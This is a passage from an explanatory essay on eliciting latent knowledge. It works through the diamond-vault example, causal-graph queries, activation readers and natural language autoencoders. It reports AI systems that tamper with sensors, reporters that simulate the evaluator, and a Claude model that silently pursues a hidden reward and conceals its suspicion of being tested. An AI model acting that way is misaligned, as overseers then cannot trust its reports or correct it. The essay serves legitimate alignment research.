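Networks given many past positions represented the ellipse, while those given only two represented the force. The longer history also made predictions more accurate, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. If the designers had selected the network that predicted best, they would have got Kepler's description rather than Newton's.

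The reply explains much of the original failure, but the evidence for a Newtonian model is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + force × Δt²

for a planet of unit mass. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the next one accurately therefore has to compute something very close to the force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes quantities that the task itself demands in this way. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of training the networks on new tasks.

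An intervention would distinguish the two descriptions. If a rocket pushed the planet onto a new orbit, a network that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep using points from the old orbit, while one that computed the force could recover after two new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the second kind of network would cope with situations far outside its training data.

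## Asking a recovered causal model what the network knows

A network may compute the force on a planet to predict the planet's next position, but it outputs only the position. An overseer who wants to know the force has to extract it from inside the network and then decide whether to believe the answer. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the general problem of how to train a network to report what it knows about events that its outputs don't show.

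### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates locks, sensors and other machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

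Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't predict the camera's picture afterwards. Whether this is true depends on the footage. If a false picture hid the theft forever, a network trained only to predict the picture wouldn't need to represent the diamond, much as the Othello networks seem to have grouped boards that allow the same moves. But if the thief puts up a fake screen that may later rip, the predictor has to keep track of what is behind it.

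The reporter, a second output added to get at this knowledge, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

The report assumes, as a test case, that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, which is a DAG with a probability for each variable given its parents. One possible reporter is the direct translator, which works out the person's variables from the predictor's. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Another is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would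 believe.

| Case | Camera picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Empty stand | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, photograph visibly taped over the lens | Diamond | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, video feed secretly replaced | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first three cases. The two reporters give the same answers on those cases, so they have the same loss, and training on these labels doesn't favor the translator. If someone mistakenly labels the fourth case "yes", the human simulator has a lower loss than the translator.

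Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to separate the two. A person who plans the tampering can label cases that would fool other people, and AI assistants could help people understand still more. But a simulator that reasons as well as the best-informed person would also get those cases right, and would fail only when the predictor relied on something no person or assistant understood.

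They also consider penalizing the reporter itself. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator, which only has to look up a few variables, over the simulator, which must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation may get more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of the human stays the same size. Another penalty applies when the reporter uses the predicted picture, which the predictor computes last. This fails if a thief tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone.

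These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, and they don't claim that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training can't guarantee an honest agent in two cases. In the first, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference between agents that do equally well in training. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. In the second, the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern. Every agent that performs optimally then simulates the evaluator. Such an agent may have learned the correct causal model, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, and use it to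 work out which answer the evaluator will reward.

The theorem leaves open methods that examine the network's internals. It assumes the agent and its developers use the same variables, and it covers questions about the values of those variables but not about the arrows between them.

### The vault as a causal graph

Suppose that a researcher has recovered a causal graph from the predictor, with every variable correctly named. A thief breaks in on 20% of nights and always takes the diamond. Half of the thieves also make the camera show an old picture of it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are

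R = U₁ (thief)

T = R × U₂ (camera tampered with)

D = 1 − R (diamond present)

I = max(D, T) (picture shows the diamond)

where U₁ and U₂ equal 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. The overseer could then ask the following questions.

| Question | In symbols | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the picture show the diamond? | P(I = 1) | 0.90 |
| Will the diamond be there? | P(D = 1) | 0.80 |
| The picture shows the diamond. Is it there? | P(D = 1 \| I = 1) | 0.89 |
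| We make the camera tamper-proof. Will the picture show the diamond? | P(I = 1 \| do(T = 0)) | 0.80 |
| A thief tampered with the camera and the picture shows the diamond. Would it have done so without the tampering? | P(I = 1 under T = 0 \| T = 1, I = 1) | 0 |

The overseer can answer the second question without the arrows if they can read the diamond variable directly, but they need the arrows to predict the effect of an action. Suppose another graph had an arrow from tampering to theft, because thieves who disable the camera can then get past the guards. This graph could produce the same frequencies as the true one, but it would imply that making the camera tamper-proof raises the chance of keeping the diamond from 0.80 to 0.89, while in the true graph the chance stays at 0.80.

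Arrows can also help the researcher work out which activations represent the diamond. Suppose two groups of activations both match the diamond on every night without tampering, so a probe can't distinguish the group that means "diamond present" from the one that means "picture shows the diamond". The researcher takes a run in which a thief empties the vault in full view of the camera, and sets "tampered" to yes inside the network, perhaps using activations from the run with the taped photograph. If the network computes the picture from the diamond and the tampering, the picture group should change from no to yes. The diamond group should stay at no, since tampering with the camera doesn't return the diamond to the vault.

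This doesn't yet rule out a third possibility, that the supposed diamond group represents what a viewer would believe. A viewer who could see the tape would know that the picture was false, so a group representing the viewer's belief would stay at no as well. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to set "tampered" to yes while leaving the visible signs of tampering at no. A group that represents the viewer's belief should then change to yes, while one that represents the diamond should stay at no.

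The edit recreates the secretly replaced feed inside the network, so the researcher knows the right answer without a labelled example. This is the main advantage of a causal model over more training answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte overwrote the weight of one arrow, and their result suggests that edits of this general kind can work in a small network. The vault test also requires the network to encode tampering separately from the visible signs of tampering. The edited activations might not be too unnatural, because the predictor's training video could have included hidden tampering that nobody could label.

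### Nodes without names

A graph learner applied to activations returns arrows between numbered nodes, and someone has to find out what the nodes mean. Comparing them with cases that people have labelled can't show whether a node represents the diamond's presence or a viewer's belief about it, because the two always agree in those cases. The vault test can distinguish them, but only after someone has identified the tampering node. A researcher would probably have to start from the actions and the picture, whose meanings are known, and work inwards.

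There may also be no diamond node, because the predictor might represent only atoms or use abstractions that people lack. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and they worry most about messy representations that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all. They compare the overseer to someone given computer code that simulates our universe. The right correspondence between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once found, but they had no general procedure for recognising it.

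A more complicated translation makes a match easier to find but less trustworthy, because an unrestricted map can do the reasoning itself, as Sutter and colleagues proved. A map that recovers the video and then reasons about it as a person would is a human simulator, even if the researcher meant to build a translator.

### What a usable query needs

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Methods that bear on it |
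|---|---|---|
| The right variables | The graph includes the picture but not the diamond | Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation readers |
| Correct arrows | The overseer pays for a tamper-proof camera and loses the diamond anyway | Interventions on activations, extraction from an agent's choices, and DAG learners where their assumptions hold |
| Evidence that the network uses them | The diamond variable has no effect on the predictions | Interchange interventions, overwriting, steering |
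| Coverage of the case at hand | The graph is right on ordinary nights and wrong when someone replaces the feed | Tests on new kinds of case, and edits that create the case inside the network |
| A translation into the overseer's terms | The answer is "node 38 is on" | Labelled easy cases, activation readers, models built with named variables |

Some methods meet one requirement by assuming another. Richens and Everitt's extraction, for example, avoids translation only because the overseer names the variables at the start. The same-layer graphs from GPT-2 had readable features but no sound causal arrows.

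Coverage is the hardest requirement to check, because the overseer most needs an answer in situations unlike any that people could label. Testing on the taped photograph gives some evidence about the replaced feed, but how much depends on whether the network handles both the same way.

### Readers that put activations into words

Much recent work on large language models trains a second model to describe activations in words, without recovering a causal graph. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer any question about another model's activations, including questions about information that the text doesn't state.

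*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a reader of this kind may take a shortcut by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. In the vault, this would mean reconstructing the video and guessing what happened, as the human simulator does. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that a concept may also be present in the activations without the oracle putting it into words.

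In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an activation into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards them for making the reconstructed activation close to the original, so it doesn't need correct answers about what the network knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

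One of their cases resembles a vault with a faulty sensor. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The decoded texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

They also tested whether editing a decoded text changes the model's behaviour. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded text, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that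 the model uses what the text describes. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

The decoded texts can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't state. They indicated that Opus suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten evaluations, Opus never mentioned the suspicion. Nobody can observe the model's true belief, but the measured rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. On one evaluation, however, the texts did not show suspicions that the model had written down.

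The texts often contain false details about the input, though their general themes are more reliable. This is a serious weakness for an overseer, who needs to know details such as whether someone replaced the camera feed.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on identifying a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with decoded descriptions of its own activations than with the original document. This is fairly direct evidence that the activations held information missing from the model's answers when it was given the document.

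They had less success with counterfactuals. In one test, the reader had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have answered without the hint. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. One explanation they suggest is that the activations contain little information about counterfactuals.

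Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this more broadly. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. In the main test, another AI model read a transcript and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

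The decoded texts nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that really did change the behaviour. The result concerns causes of a model's behaviour, not causes in the world, so it doesn't show that a reader would miss an arrow between tampering and the picture. It does suggest that current readers are better at naming variables than at finding arrows. They may be good enough for finding out whether the diamond is there, but not for finding out what would happen if someone protected the camera.

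### Asking the model directly

A language model can also answer questions directly, and a reader adds less when the model is stronger. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B.

Training can improve a model's answers about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models also got better at a kind of test they hadn't been trained on, where a hint was planted in the prompt. The researchers could label every training example by making the edit and running the model again. An overseer can't label examples this way for the vault, because the overseer is uncertain about the diamond, not about the model's next answer.

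Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a reader over asking the model a follow-up question. When asked, the model can draw conclusions that it hadn't drawn at the time, and the method relies on it to answer honestly. Models may also be unable to report much of what they compute. Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 research, carried by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

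*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make direct answers more honest. It uses evaluators of varying quality during training, telling the model how good each one is. In use, the model is asked for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. Training never includes an ideal evaluator, so the method still depends on how the model generalises.

### Building in named variables from the start

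Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would have named variables from the start, so there would be no need to recover a hidden graph. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a network that generates explanatory hypotheses, in effect a distribution over causal models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the part that makes predictions, in which each variable is a true-or-false statement in ordinary language.

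The training data separate facts from reports. "A guard said that the diamond was in the vault" is a report, and the system can accept that the guard said it. "The diamond is in the vault" is a hypothesis whose probability the system has to estimate. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that would account for the reports, and must include the hypothesis that each report is true. With the probabilities in the vault example, a system that had seen only the picture should give "the camera showed the diamond" a probability of 1 and "the diamond is in the vault" 0.89. The overseer could ask separately what a guard would say.

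This would solve the translation problem if the statements kept their ordinary meanings. But people can rarely check hidden facts, so training might give "the diamond is in the vault" a meaning closer to "people would say that the diamond is in the vault". Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the factual meaning because one fact can explain many separate reports, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network could still contain beliefs that its statements can't express.

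Their paper gives requirements for sorting facts from reports but no finished algorithm, and its results are theoretical. In July, Bengio's non-profit LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would first be used to estimate whether another AI system's actions could cause harm and to block any that are too risky.
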